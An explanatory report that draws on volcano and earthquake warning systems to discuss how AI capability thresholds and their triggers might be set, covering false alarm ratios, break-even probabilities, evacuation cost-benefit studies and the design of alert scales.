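# Setting AI capability thresholds: what volcano and earthquake alert systems teach about false alarms and missed warnings

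## Alert levels, capability thresholds and the two kinds of error

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a company's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Developers of the most advanced AI models began to adopt such thresholds in 2023 for abilities such as giving expert advice on biological weapons or carrying out serious cyberattacks. Nobody can observe these abilities directly, so a developer has to run tests and interpret the scores. A developer that reacts too early delays or restricts a useful product for no gain in safety, while one that reacts too late has already released a dangerous model or stored it where a thief can copy it.

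Volcano observatories and earthquake agencies face the same two errors. Volcanologists cannot see the magma under a mountain, so they infer what it is doing from earthquakes, gas and swelling ground, and officials then decide whether to move people. If they evacuate a town and nothing erupts, residents lose income and perhaps some trust in the next warning. If they wait and the volcano erupts, people die. These agencies have issued public warnings for decades, and anyone can compare those warnings with what happened next. AI developers have only a few years of such experience, which is the main reason to study the older record.

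### From measurement to action

In a warning system, an instrument takes a measurement, someone judges what it means and sends a message, and someone acts on that message. *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes these parts for ShakeAlert, which covers the US West Coast: sensors, fast data links, analysis and a decision to alert, a clear message, and mass notification to the people at risk.

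Any of these parts can fail while the others work. Between October 2019 and September 2023, ShakeAlert sent 41 public alerts and missed 12 earthquakes. It put seven of the twelve in the wrong place and underestimated the magnitude of five, partly because the earthquakes were at the edge of the sensor network or outside it. Message delivery was a separate weak point. Alerts sent through the federal Wireless Emergency Alert system often reached phones after the shaking had started, while phone apps mostly delivered them with less than five seconds' delay. A late alert is not much better than none for someone in a shaking building, so a missed event is best defined as one that had no adequate warning beforehand, even if an alert was sent.

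The last step, action, varies enormously in how disruptive it is. An elevator that stops at the nearest floor and opens its doors delays its passengers by about a minute, while an evacuation can last for weeks. The less disruptive the response, the less certainty it needs. This threshold can be expressed as the break-even probability, which is the probability of the event at which acting and not acting have the same expected loss.

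### Volcanic unrest and alert levels

Unrest is volcanic activity above the normal background, and it may or may not lead to an eruption. The US Geological Survey (USGS) counts steaming, small earthquakes and escaping gas as normal if they stay within the volcano's typical range between eruptions. Unrest is therefore relative to each volcano's history, and an observatory that has only recently installed instruments has little history to compare with.

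Observatories publish their judgement as an alert level, one rung of a scale that states how threatening the volcano is at present. The American scale, in USGS's *Alert Level System*, has four rungs:

| Alert level | Condition of the volcano |
|---|---|
| NORMAL | Background activity, no eruption |
| ADVISORY | Unrest above the known background |
| WATCH | Heightened or escalating unrest with a greater potential for eruption, at an uncertain time; or an eruption with limited hazards |
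| WARNING | A hazardous eruption is imminent, underway or suspected |

The scale ranks danger, not progress towards an eruption. According to Big Island Video News' *Volcano Alert Level, Aviation Color Code Explained* (2022), Kīlauea in Hawaii was erupting in November 2022 and stood at WATCH, a level that a volcano can also reach without erupting. ADVISORY also applies to a volcano that has calmed markedly after a higher level but that scientists are still watching closely for renewed activity. A stand-down means lowering a level, or lifting a response, after the evidence has changed.

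Countries disagree about what an alert level should contain. American and New Zealand levels describe what the volcano is doing and leave the response to others, whereas Japan's levels, in use since 2007, specify danger areas and the measures people should take there, as ESKP's *Volcanic Alert Systems* explains. The only world standard is the set of colour codes that warn aircraft about ash. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, from the World Organization of Volcano Observatories (WOVO), attributes this to wide differences in volcanoes, monitoring and the needs of people living nearby. It also cautions outsiders against posting their own alert levels, because a posted level can have major effects on public safety and the economy. Even a level that only describes the volcano can have these effects.

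### Two kinds of earthquake notice

Seismologists cannot predict earthquakes, so their warnings take two different forms. The first is earthquake early warning, which detects an earthquake that has already begun. According to USGS's *Earthquake Early Warning Overview*, a rupturing fault sends out fast primary waves, which travel at about 3.7 miles per second and seldom shake the ground hard, and slower, more damaging waves, which travel at about 2.5 miles per second. Sensors near the fault detect the fast waves and send data that travel faster than either kind of wave. The damaging waves take about 20 seconds to reach a place 50 miles from the source, so people there get up to 20 seconds of warning, minus the time the system takes to issue the alert.

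The second form is a statement that the risk of a large earthquake is higher than usual for some days. Japan issued both forms on April 20, 2026, after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake struck off the Sanriku coast at 16:52. The Japan Meteorological Agency sent an early warning 19.8 seconds after its instruments first detected the waves, and at 19:30 it issued an advisory about a possible subsequent earthquake, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore of Sanriku on April 20* (2026).

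According to *Megaquakes along the Japan and Chishima Trenches* (2025), from Japan's Cabinet Office, the agency issues the advisory when an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more occurs in or near the zone where the authorities expect a giant one. The rule is based on two precedents. In 1963 a magnitude 8.5 earthquake followed a magnitude 7.0 by about 18 hours, and in 2011 the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake came two days after a 7.3. Worldwide, though, a large earthquake follows only about one time in a hundred. A Japan Data report, *Earthquake Advisory* (2026), gives the usual likelihood as 0.1%, so the advisory marks a tenfold rise in a risk that is still low.

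The response matches those odds. For about a week, people carry on with normal life without evacuating in advance, but they keep an emergency kit by the bed and stay ready to run from a tsunami. The Cabinet Office chose a week because people cannot stay alert for much longer, and it says the danger may last longer than that. *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* reports that when the April advisory ended, Kota Iwamura of the Cabinet Office repeated at a press conference that a major earthquake could still occur.

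Japan had issued its first such advisory in December 2025, and no major earthquake followed, according to the Canadian news outlet CFJC Today. The advisory was a false alarm, meaning a warning not followed by the event, but issuing it was hardly a mistake. At odds of one in a hundred, about 99 of every 100 correctly issued advisories will end this way. The Cabinet Office accepts this because it estimates that a giant earthquake there could kill about 199,000 people in the worst case.

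### Capability thresholds and if-then commitments

The AI counterpart to such a rule is the if-then commitment. A developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model's release or further development if they are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits him, METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities), the researcher Paul Christiano and the UK government, among others, with pioneering it.

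His worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Suppose a model's step-by-step advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage matters because anyone with the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer unable to meet both requirements should not release or even keep the model.

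Part of the attraction was political. People who expected dangerous models within a year or two could sign the same commitment as people who expected them never, because the second group thought it would require little of them beyond some testing. Developers also got a planning target. A company that expected to reach the threshold in two years knew how soon its security had to improve. Voluntary commitments also gave governments a trial run of rules they might later impose. The bargain between optimists and pessimists is easiest to keep while the threshold is far away, because the commitment becomes a real burden for everyone once a model comes close.

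In *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, from May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep its risks below them. The text did not specify what the companies should measure. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three options in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Computing power used in training is easy to measure early on, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. A regulator would ideally use an estimate of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The three researchers judge such estimates still highly unreliable for AI. Capability is more closely tied to harm than computing power is, and easier to assess than risk.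 They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

### Threshold, trigger and response

People use the word "threshold" for two different things, and the confusion matters. A capability threshold is a state of the world: the model either can or cannot guide a novice to a weapon, whatever anyone has measured. A trigger is an observed value, such as a test score or an estimated probability, at which a set response becomes due. The response is an action. When a developer fixes all three in advance as one commitment, the result is a tripwire. (Karnofsky uses "tripwire capability" for the threshold alone.)

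Japan's advisory keeps these parts separate. The state of concern is a fault being closer than usual to a giant rupture, which no instrument can measure. The trigger is a magnitude 7 earthquake in a defined area, which a seismologist can confirm within hours. The response is a week of readiness. Someone who thinks the trigger is badly chosen can still agree with others on whether an earthquake has met it.

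Developers can't easily observe whether an AI model has reached a capability threshold. Karnofsky describes an experiment that would settle the matter, in which determined novices with some money, basic equipment and access to the model would try to produce and release a weapon, and their results would be compared with those of a group without the model. Nobody can run this experiment, so developers rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do in a dangerous domain. Most of these evaluations set tasks easier than the real one, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easier task is probably well short of the threshold, but passing one doesn't show whether the model has reached it.

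A model's failure on a test is good evidence that it lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to bring that capability out. This effort is called elicitation, and it can involve tools, prompting or further training. Weak elicitation can make a capable model look harmless.

Because of this uncertainty, developers can set the trigger below the threshold. Google DeepMind built such a margin into the first version of its safety framework. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) calls the company's thresholds "Critical Capability Levels" and describes separate "early warning evaluations" meant to alert staff while a model is still approaching one. Under a precautionary trigger, the developer must respond as soon as it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer that adopts one accepts that it will sometimes restrict a model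 that lacks the dangerous ability.

### False alarms and missed events

Every yes-or-no warning has one of four outcomes, and the usual way to record them is a two-by-two table. The classic example comes from tornadoes. From March to May 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether tornadoes would occur in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, go back over his results:

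| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| **No warning** | 23 (missed events) | 2,680 (correct non-events) | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time, but critics soon noticed that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have scored 98.2%. Overall accuracy is close to useless for rare events because the score depends mostly on days when nothing happens. Finley did have skill, though, since 28 of his 100 tornado warnings were correct, compared with about two if he had issued them at random.

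The size of his false alarm problem depends on the denominator. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were not followed by the event, which was 72 of 100, or 72%. The false alarm rate is the share of non-events for which he issued a warning, which was 72 of 2,752, or 2.6%. EUMeTrain's *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* points out that this rate is equivalent to the false positive rate in medical testing. Even specialists can confuse the two terms. A *Corrigendum* (2009) to a paper about this distinction corrects, among other things, a two-by-two table that was laid out the wrong way round.

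The two figures come apart because tornadoes are rare. Write *p* for the share of occasions on which the event occurs, *H* for the share of events that get a warning, and *F* for the false alarm rate. Then

false alarm ratio = *F*(1 − *p*) / [*F*(1 − *p*) + *Hp*]

Finley's hit rate *H* was 55% and his false alarm rate *F* was 2.6%, with tornadoes on 1.8% of occasions. If *H* and *F* stayed the same but tornadoes occurred half the time, the share of his warnings that were false would drop from 72% to about 5%. If tornadoes occurred on one occasion in a thousand, it would rise to 98%. A forecaster can thus be very good at recognising quiet days and still be wrong in nearly every warning. Residents who complain of constant false alarms and scientists who defend their instrument as precise may both be citing correct figures.

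Neither figure includes the 23 tornadoes for which Finley gave no warning. Ebert and Milne quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who observed that people widely regard a missed event as worse than a false alarm, so forecasters of rare and severe events tend to warn more often than the events occur. Finley, for example, issued 100 warnings, and 51 tornadoes occurred.

For an AI threshold, the "event" is that the model actually has the dangerous ability. A false alarm means placing heavy safeguards on a model that lacks the ability, and a missed event means releasing a model without those safeguards when it has the ability. Filling in the table is much harder than it was for Finley, who could count tornadoes. No one overlooks a large eruption near a town, but an ability that testers failed to bring out may stay hidden for months after release. AI developers, unlike volcano observatories, also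 build what they monitor, sell access to it and replace it with a stronger version every few months. Because of these differences, some lessons from volcanoes and earthquakes could fail to apply to AI, so each needs to be tested separately before it shapes a threshold.

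## Where to set a trigger when the signal is uncertain

An official watching a restless volcano has to pick a probability at which to act. Suppose that acting costs *C*, that the event would cause a loss *L* if nobody acted, and that acting in time would avert a share *e* of that loss. Let *P* be the probability of the event on present evidence. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *PL*. Acting has an expected cost of *C* + *P*(1 − *e*)*L*, because the official pays for the response in any case and still suffers whatever loss it cannot prevent. Acting is cheaper on average when

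*P* > *C* / (*eL*)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If a response costs $1 million and would avert 80% of a $50 million loss, break-even is 2.5%, so an official can be right to act even when the disaster is very unlikely. A less effective response needs a higher probability to justify it. If an evacuation would get only half as many people out in time at the same cost, the break-even probability doubles.

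### A trigger for each rung

Most agencies have several responses available, from calling in extra staff to emptying a city. The official should then compare each response with the next cheaper one, and not just with doing nothing. A rung's trigger is its extra cost divided by the extra loss it averts. Take an invented town that stands to lose $1,000 million in an eruption:

| Response | Total cost ($ million) | Loss averted ($ million) | Trigger |
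|---|---|---|---|
| Put buses and emergency crews on standby | 1 | 100 | 1/100 = 1% |
| Also move hospital patients and frail residents | 10 | 400 | 9/300 = 3% |
| Evacuate everyone | 60 | 900 | 50/500 = 10% |

Full evacuation breaks even with doing nothing at a probability of 60/900, or 6.7%. Between 6.7% and 10%, however, moving only the frail is cheaper than either. At 8%, its expected total cost is $58 million, against $68 million for full evacuation and $80 million for doing nothing. A town with good intermediate measures can therefore wait longer before evacuating everyone. The triggers also have to rise with each more drastic response. If a response has a higher trigger than the next more drastic one, it is never the cheapest choice and the town can drop it.

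Warner Marzocchi, of Italy's National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology, and Gordon Woo, of the firm Risk Management Solutions, recommend early preparations of this kind in *Principles of volcanic risk metrics* (2009). They argue that even a low probability of eruption can justify putting emergency services on high alert, commandeering extra transport and shutting down some safety-critical systems. Frail people should leave before others because an eruption would kill a larger share of them, partly through breathing and heart trouble. The trigger for tourists should also be lower, because they have homes elsewhere and a false alarm does them less harm.

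### Choosing a cut-off on an imperfect signal

Monitoring staff usually start with a raw signal, such as a count of small earthquakes, but the count is higher in some weeks with no eruption to follow than in some weeks before an eruption. Signal detection theory describes how to choose a cut-off for a signal like this. A lower cut-off catches more eruptions but also produces more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the hit rate *H* against the false alarm rate *F* for every possible cut-off. Changing the cut-off moves the agency to another point on the same curve. Better instruments raise the whole curve, so the agency can catch more eruptions at the same false alarm rate.

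The agency should keep lowering its cut-off for as long as the extra hits are worth more than the extra false alarms. With *p* again standing for the share of occasions on which the event occurs, it should stop where the slope of the curve equals

[(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*C* / (*eL* − *C*)]

The first factor is large for rare events, which raises the cut-off. The second is small when a missed event does far more harm than the response, which lowers it. The slope is also the number of times likelier the signal must be before an event than on an ordinary occasion. With a break-even probability of 1%, the signal must be about ten times likelier for an event that occurs on one occasion in 1,000, and about 100 times likelier for one that occurs on one occasion in 10,000. The break-even probability itself doesn't depend on how rare the event is.

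Different people need different cut-offs. In 1884, a tornado followed 28% of Sergeant Finley's warnings and 0.9% of the occasions when he gave none. Acting on his warnings benefited anyone whose precautions became worthwhile at a probability between those two figures. A farmer who could shelter with almost no effort did better to shelter whether or not Finley gave a warning, and someone whose precautions were worthwhile only above 28% did better to ignore him.

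Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, tested cut-offs for a machine-learning model that scores seismic data from 0 to 1 for signs of an eruption within 48 hours. They ran it on past data from five volcanoes that they had left out of its training. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, a cut-off of 0.8 would have caught the eruption but also raised 40 false alarms. The researchers estimated the cost of closing the mountain for a day at $1 million and the cost of missing the eruption at $400 million. The false alarms would therefore have cost about 10% of the avoidable loss, leaving a net saving of about 90%. This calculation covers one eruption and assumes that every closure would have emptied the summit.

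At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the best cut-off was a score between about 0.85 and 0.90. Ardid and colleagues assumed that each day of false alarm costs about half a million dollars and a missed eruption costs $20 million, so an alert breaks even when the probability of eruption is a few percent. A score of 0.85 must therefore correspond to a probability much lower than 85%, and they call the score a "likelihood proxy". An AI model's test score also needs to be converted to a probability before anyone compares it with a break-even probability.

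### Vesuvius and Campi Flegrei

In *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, Woo (2008) adapted the break-even rule to evacuation. *R* is the economic loss per evacuee, *V* is the money value of a life, and *E* is the share of evacuees whose lives the evacuation would save if the volcano erupted. Evacuating *N* people costs *NR* and averts a loss of *ENV* if the volcano erupts, so the break-even probability is *R*/(*EV*). This doesn't depend on *N*, so a village and a city with the same *R*, *E* and *V* have the same trigger.

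Marzocchi and Woo (2007), in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, applied the rule to Vesuvius in a simulated crisis. Their 2009 paper gives the numbers. They inferred *V* from an Italian scheme that offered families €30,000 to move out of the red zone, the area that officials would evacuate before an eruption. With 3.5 people per family, the offer was about €8,600 per person. Vesuvius has had about three large eruptions in 2,000 years, and another would send pyroclastic flows, fast currents of hot gas and rock, over roughly 15% of the surrounding area. A resident therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in a large eruption over the next 40 years. Paying €8,600 to remove that risk implies a value of about €860,000 per life, which Marzocchi and Woo rounded down to €800,000.

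A three-month evacuation costs about €8,000 per person in lost output, so *R*/*V* is 1%. The estimate for *E* is about 10%, because the flows would miss most of the red zone and some residents would still be there when the eruption came. Dividing 1% by 10% gives a trigger of 10%, at which about nine in ten evacuations would be false alarms.

Campi Flegrei, a wide volcanic depression on the other side of Naples, needs a different method because nobody knows where the next vent will open. Marzocchi and Woo divided the map into one-kilometre squares and estimated the chance that a pyroclastic flow would reach each square within a month. Nearly everyone in a square the flow reached would die, so *E* is about 1 and the trigger is 1%. In their example, the probability of an eruption was 20%, and the signs of unrest were clustered beneath a hill called Monte Nuovo. The evacuation zone consisted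 of the squares where the chance of a flow was above 1%.

The two triggers are nearly equivalent, although their probabilities differ by a factor of ten. The Vesuvius figure is the probability of an eruption, in which evacuation would save the lives of about one in ten residents. The Campi Flegrei figure is the probability that a flow reaches a particular square. In both places, the authorities would evacuate people once the chance that leaving would save a given person's life reached about 1%. Comparing triggers therefore requires first checking what event each probability refers to.

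Scientists have a professional reason to wait for more certainty. A volcanologist who recommends evacuation at 10% will usually be blamed for a false alarm, while a resident may find even a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow intolerable. This is one reason to set the rule during a quiet period, when others can examine the figures and nobody is under pressure.

### Auckland and the 120 false alarms

Auckland, a city of 1.6 million people, stands on a field of about 53 volcanic centres. The field last erupted 550 to 600 years ago, and scientists have never observed unrest there, according to *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* (2022). Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023), in *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, worked out when it would pay to evacuate any given location in the city. They used two lengths of evacuation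 and two values of a life, one from New Zealand's transport ministry and a lower one equal to 25 years of average output per person:

| Value of a life | Length of evacuation | Break-even probability | Evacuations per one that proves necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 3 months | 0.00826 | about 121 |
| NZ$4.46 million | 1 month | 0.00275 | about 364 |
| NZ$1.8 million | 3 months | 0.02046 | about 49 |
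| NZ$1.8 million | 1 month | 0.00682 | about 147 |

Wild and colleagues set *E* at 0.65 because 65% of residents in a survey said they would wait for an official call, while the rest would leave on their own. Working backwards, we get a cost per evacuee of 0.00826 × 0.65 × NZ$4.46 million, or about NZ$23,900. That is NZ$18,000 for three months' output, plus NZ$100 a day to support the 65% of evacuees who have no friends or relatives to stay with. For one month, the cost is NZ$7,977.

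The last column of the table follows from the break-even probabilities and shows that a well-set trigger can produce almost entirely false alarms. If officials evacuate at a probability of exactly 0.00826, they should expect about 120 unnecessary evacuations for each necessary one, a false alarm ratio of 99.2%. At NZ$23,931 each, the 121 evacuations cost about NZ$2.9 million per resident, which equals the expected loss that the necessary one averts (65% of NZ$4.46 million).

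The real proportion would probably be less extreme, because the probability may jump well past the trigger between estimates, and some of the 120 evacuations would precede an eruption that hit a different part of the city. With centuries between eruptions, Auckland will never see enough evacuations to check the ratio. If the city evacuates once and nothing happens, residents will learn almost nothing about whether the trigger was right. A fair inquiry would have to look at the probabilities and costs that officials had at the time, which is why Marzocchi and Woo want a written record of how each decision was made.

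### Objections to the calculation

Many people object to putting any price on life. Wild and colleagues acknowledge that doing so conflicts with Kantian ethics, which treats each person as an end and never merely as a means. They also acknowledge that the rule allows some deaths. Under one setting in their simulated crisis, an eruption the next day would be expected to kill between about 300 and 1,800 people outside the boundary, depending on the zone.

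The usual reply is that any rule for evacuating puts a price on life, stated or not. Wild and colleagues calculated that price for Auckland's existing contingency plan, which draws a five-kilometre margin around the area where the vent may open. If planners draw that area to have a 95% chance of containing the vent, the plan implies NZ$113 million per life. At 50%, it implies NZ$3.3 million. A technical choice can therefore change an unstated price more than thirtyfold, though this does not answer the Kantian. Even a large cut in the stated price leaves the trigger low. Reducing the value of a life from NZ$4.46 million to NZ$1.8 million raises the three-month trigger from 0.8% to 2%, and both figures are far below the confidence a cautious scientist might want.

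A fixed value of life can also treat regions unequally. Output per person is lower in Waikato than in Auckland, so the calculated cost of an evacuation is lower there, and so is the trigger. Setting the value of life at 25 years of local output per person removes the difference. If an evacuation loses a quarter of a year's output, the trigger is 1% in every region, before adding housing costs and dividing by *E*.

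Nobody knows the probability to within a fraction of a percent, but an official only has to know whether it is above or below break-even. Disagreement among experts is no reason to wait either, because expected cost depends on the average probability, however widely the estimates vary. If half a panel says 0.1% and the other half says 3%, an official who trusts both halves equally should use the average, 1.55%, which is nearly twice the Auckland trigger of 0.826%.

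Low triggers, however, are very sensitive to the assumptions behind the estimate. The model in *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* gave half its weight to current earthquakes and half to the prior assumption that a vent could open anywhere in the field. Because of that assumption, places far from any earthquake kept about a 4.7% chance of lying within five kilometres of the vent if an eruption occurred. With the 1.43% trigger from an earlier study, an eruption probability of only 31% put the entire field in the evacuation zone. The zone grew even as the earthquakes gave clearer evidence of where the vent would open. Wild and colleagues largely fixed this by giving the earthquakes more weight as their number increased. Someone has to look for such errors before a crisis, because a default software setting could otherwise lead to the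 evacuation of a whole city.

When costs are also uncertain, Ardid and colleagues suggest starting with a cut-off that does reasonably well under many assumptions. At Whakaari, a cut-off of about 0.65 to 0.70 on their model's score was worth using across a wide range of costs. The cut-off that looked best in hindsight was close to 0.90, where a few more missed eruptions would wipe out the benefit. A high cut-off is risky when missed eruptions do far more harm than false alarms, even though it may look cautious.

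The arithmetic breaks down when the possible loss has no limit. If *L* is infinite, the break-even probability is zero, and an official would have to take every precaution against every conceivable disaster. The remedy is to split the hazard into scenarios of different sizes and weigh each by its own probability:

act when *P*₁*e*₁*L*₁ + *P*₂*e*₂*L*₂ + … > *C*

Marzocchi and Woo used similar reasoning in a dispute over Vesuvius. Some volcanologists wanted the emergency plan to cover an eruption like the one that destroyed Pompeii in AD 79, which would mean evacuating a wider outer zone. Even if a large eruption were certain, there would be only about a 10% chance of one that big. At those odds, evacuating the outer zone would be justified only if more than a tenth of its residents would owe their lives to leaving. Marzocchi and Woo thought that unlikely and supported the smaller plan.

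This reply works less well for a hazard without a geological record, because the expected loss can then be dominated by the worst scenario, whose probability experts know least about. Regulators sometimes set a ceiling on the frequency of a disaster instead, as they do in aviation. Marzocchi and Woo object that there is no clear basis for choosing a ceiling on accidents with many deaths. That is true, but for a loss from which society could not recover, a somewhat arbitrary ceiling may be easier to defend than an expected loss that depends mostly on a guess. Whoever sets the ceiling should still say what must be given up to stay under it.

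The break-even calculation also adds up everyone's costs and benefits regardless of who bears them. At Whakaari, as Ardid and colleagues note, a closure costs tour operators and visitors money, while a missed eruption kills visitors and guides and leaves public agencies with the rescue and the lawsuits. The calculation also leaves out some costs that belong in *C*, such as disease among evacuees and lost trust in later warnings. After people fled Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in 1991, for example, measles broke out in an evacuation centre.

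Compensation can remedy some of the unfairness, but the volcano papers disagree about how it affects the trigger. Marzocchi and Woo say that giving evacuees food or an allowance reduces their costs and so lowers the trigger. Wild and colleagues count housing support as an added cost, which raises it. Both can't be right for society as a whole. A cash allowance mostly moves a cost from the evacuee to the taxpayer, while extra housing uses real resources. Compensation is worth paying because it is fair and may persuade more people to leave, but it doesn't make evacuation cheap.

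Even when a decision is beneficial on average, money cannot compensate the people who die because of it. Authorities can therefore cap the risk to any one person, whatever the economic benefit, as they already do for workers such as miners. New Zealand and Australian guidance on land use treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable. Wild and colleagues note that evacuating at this level of risk would produce larger zones than any of their four.

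### When to wait for better evidence

Even when the probability has passed break-even, an official may prefer to wait a day for more data. Call the break-even probability *B*. Let *q* be the chance that the new data will clear the alarm, leaving only a small probability *P*₀ of the event. Let *h* be the chance that the event arrives during the delay, or too soon afterwards for the response to finish. Waiting saves the cost of the response if the alarm clears, and forfeits its protection if the event comes early or the all-clear is wrong. It pays, roughly, when

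*h* < *q* × (*B* − *P*₀)

For a three-month evacuation in Auckland, *B* is 0.83%. If a day's data had a 50% chance of reducing the probability to 0.1%, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of being caught by the eruption while waiting were below about 0.36%. If even reassuring data would leave the probability above *B*, the official would evacuate anyway and would gain nothing by waiting.

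Marzocchi and Woo worked out a version for an official who expects another scientific bulletin soon. Waiting for it would leave an extra share of the population in the zone when the eruption comes. The official should evacuate at once if that share exceeds *C*/*L* multiplied by the odds that the threat will fall. With *C*/*L* at 10% and even odds, the limit is 10% of the population. If the threat is four times likelier to rise than to fall, the limit drops to 2.5%. The formula favours leaving early because it assumes the full loss whenever the threat rises, although a rising threat often subsides later. Around Naples, they would usually advise evacuating as soon as the probability reaches the trigger, because blocked roads could make a delay of a day or two very harmful.

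In some places the decisive evidence comes too late to use. Once magma under Auckland has risen to within one or two kilometres of the surface, an eruption is likely in less than 12 hours, according to work that *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* cites. Wild and colleagues allow 36 hours for residents to get ready before they start to travel. If officials waited for magma this shallow before ordering an evacuation, most people would still be at home, and the eruption would probably begin before the 36 hours were up. The simple break-even rule does not account for the time an evacuation takes, so an agency has to check separately that its trigger leaves enough time to finish the response.

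The same comparison applies to a stand-down, with the cost of keeping people away for another month replacing the cost of moving them. Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, proposed a risk-based approach for people such as farmers, whose livelihoods depend on going home. A second evacuation costs money too, so it makes sense to require more than a brief dip below the trigger before standing down. Ardid and colleagues kept each simulated Whakaari warning in force until the score had stayed below the cut-off for five days. With a cut-off of 0.7, warnings would have covered 118 of 1,645 days between 2015 and 2020, including the period before the fatal eruption.

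## How volcano alert levels are built and how accurate they have been

Volcano observatories seldom publish a probability of eruption that officials could compare with a break-even figure. They publish an alert level, and officials, tour operators and residents have to work out what it means for them. How easily they can do so depends on what evidence raises the level, whether a level describes the volcano today or also forecasts its behaviour, and whether it comes with instructions. Four countries have made quite different choices:

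| Scale | What moves the level | Present or forecast | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, 0 to 5 | Earthquakes, gas, swelling ground and other signs of magma | Both: upper levels often give a time within which an eruption could come | None in the 1991 original; danger zones or evacuations in most current versions |
| United States, four terms plus four aviation colours | Departure from background, then the danger an eruption poses | Mostly present, though the upper levels include a likely or imminent eruption | None |
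| Japan, 1 to 5 | Published criteria for each volcano, numerical where records allow | Both: Level 2 or above means an eruption is possible or underway | An action for each level from 2 up |
| New Zealand, 0 to 5 | Degree of unrest (1 and 2), then size of the current eruption (3 to 5) | Present only | None |

### The Philippine scale and its two-week window

When unrest began at Mount Pinatubo in 1991, nobody had monitored the volcano before or knew what signs had preceded its earlier eruptions. Scientists from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) and the USGS therefore decided they could not promise a specific prediction, but they thought they could distinguish several degrees of unrest and that officials could attach a plan to each. On May 13 they introduced a five-level scale adapted from schemes in Papua New Guinea, Alaska and California (Punongbayan, Newhall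 and colleagues, *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings*).

Level 1 covered low-level unrest of any origin, and Level 2 required positive evidence of magma. Level 3 meant high and increasing unrest, with an eruption "possible within 2 weeks", and Level 4 meant intense unrest, with an eruption possible within 24 hours. Level 5 meant an eruption was in progress. The criteria set no numerical thresholds for unrest.

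The time windows confused reporters and the public. The scientists used Level 3 to mean only that an eruption might come within two weeks. People first thought it meant that the volcano would erupt two weeks from the date of the warning. After the scientists explained, people concluded that it would erupt sometime during those two weeks. Punongbayan and his co-authors think the Filipino phrase for "might occur" would have been clearer than the English "possible".

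Level 5 was too broad because the scientists had intended it for large explosive eruptions but their definition did not say so. They regretted this when the eruption began with slowly emerging lava and fairly small explosions. In hindsight, they would have made the time windows less specific and distinguished small eruptions from large ones more precisely. But officials understood how the levels were ranked, and they used the levels with a hazard map to order most of the evacuations.

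The scale also required a wait of at least one week before the alert was lowered from Level 4 to Level 3, and at least 72 hours from Level 3 to Level 2. Earthquakes often die away shortly before an eruption, because the magma has finished breaking rock or has lost gas and temporarily become too stiff to rise, so a quiet day is poor evidence that the danger has passed.

PHIVOLCS now has separate scales for six volcanoes, and Pinatubo's current version fixes much of this. Level 5 requires a highly explosive eruption. Level 3 has no time window and calls for evacuating upland communities within 10 kilometres of the summit crater. The wait before leaving Level 3 or Level 4 is two weeks. An abrupt rise or drop in gas is a sign of Level 4.

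Taal's scale includes numbers, such as fewer than five volcanic earthquakes on a typical day at Level 0. At Mayon, PHIVOLCS advises people to stay out of a six-kilometre zone even at Level 0, because steam explosions can occur there without warning signs. A permanent exclusion zone protects people from the eruptions that monitoring is least likely to detect in advance, but it also keeps the land closed in quiet years.

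### The American scale and the 2006 standard

The four American terms, from NORMAL to WARNING, are for people on the ground. A parallel code of GREEN, YELLOW, ORANGE and RED is for aviation, because volcanic ash can stop a jet engine in flight. The two usually rise and fall together, but *U.S. Geological Survey's Alert Notification System for Volcanic Activity* (2006) describes when they should differ. Lava that threatens a town but produces little ash might call for WARNING on the ground and only ORANGE for aircraft. A huge ash cloud that misses inhabited areas might call for WATCH on the ground and RED for aircraft.

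USGS acknowledges that people need more than a term or a colour to decide what to do, so it sends a written description with every change of level or colour. It also does not assign NORMAL or GREEN to a volcano that has no instruments on the ground, even if it looks quiet, because nobody can confirm that it is.

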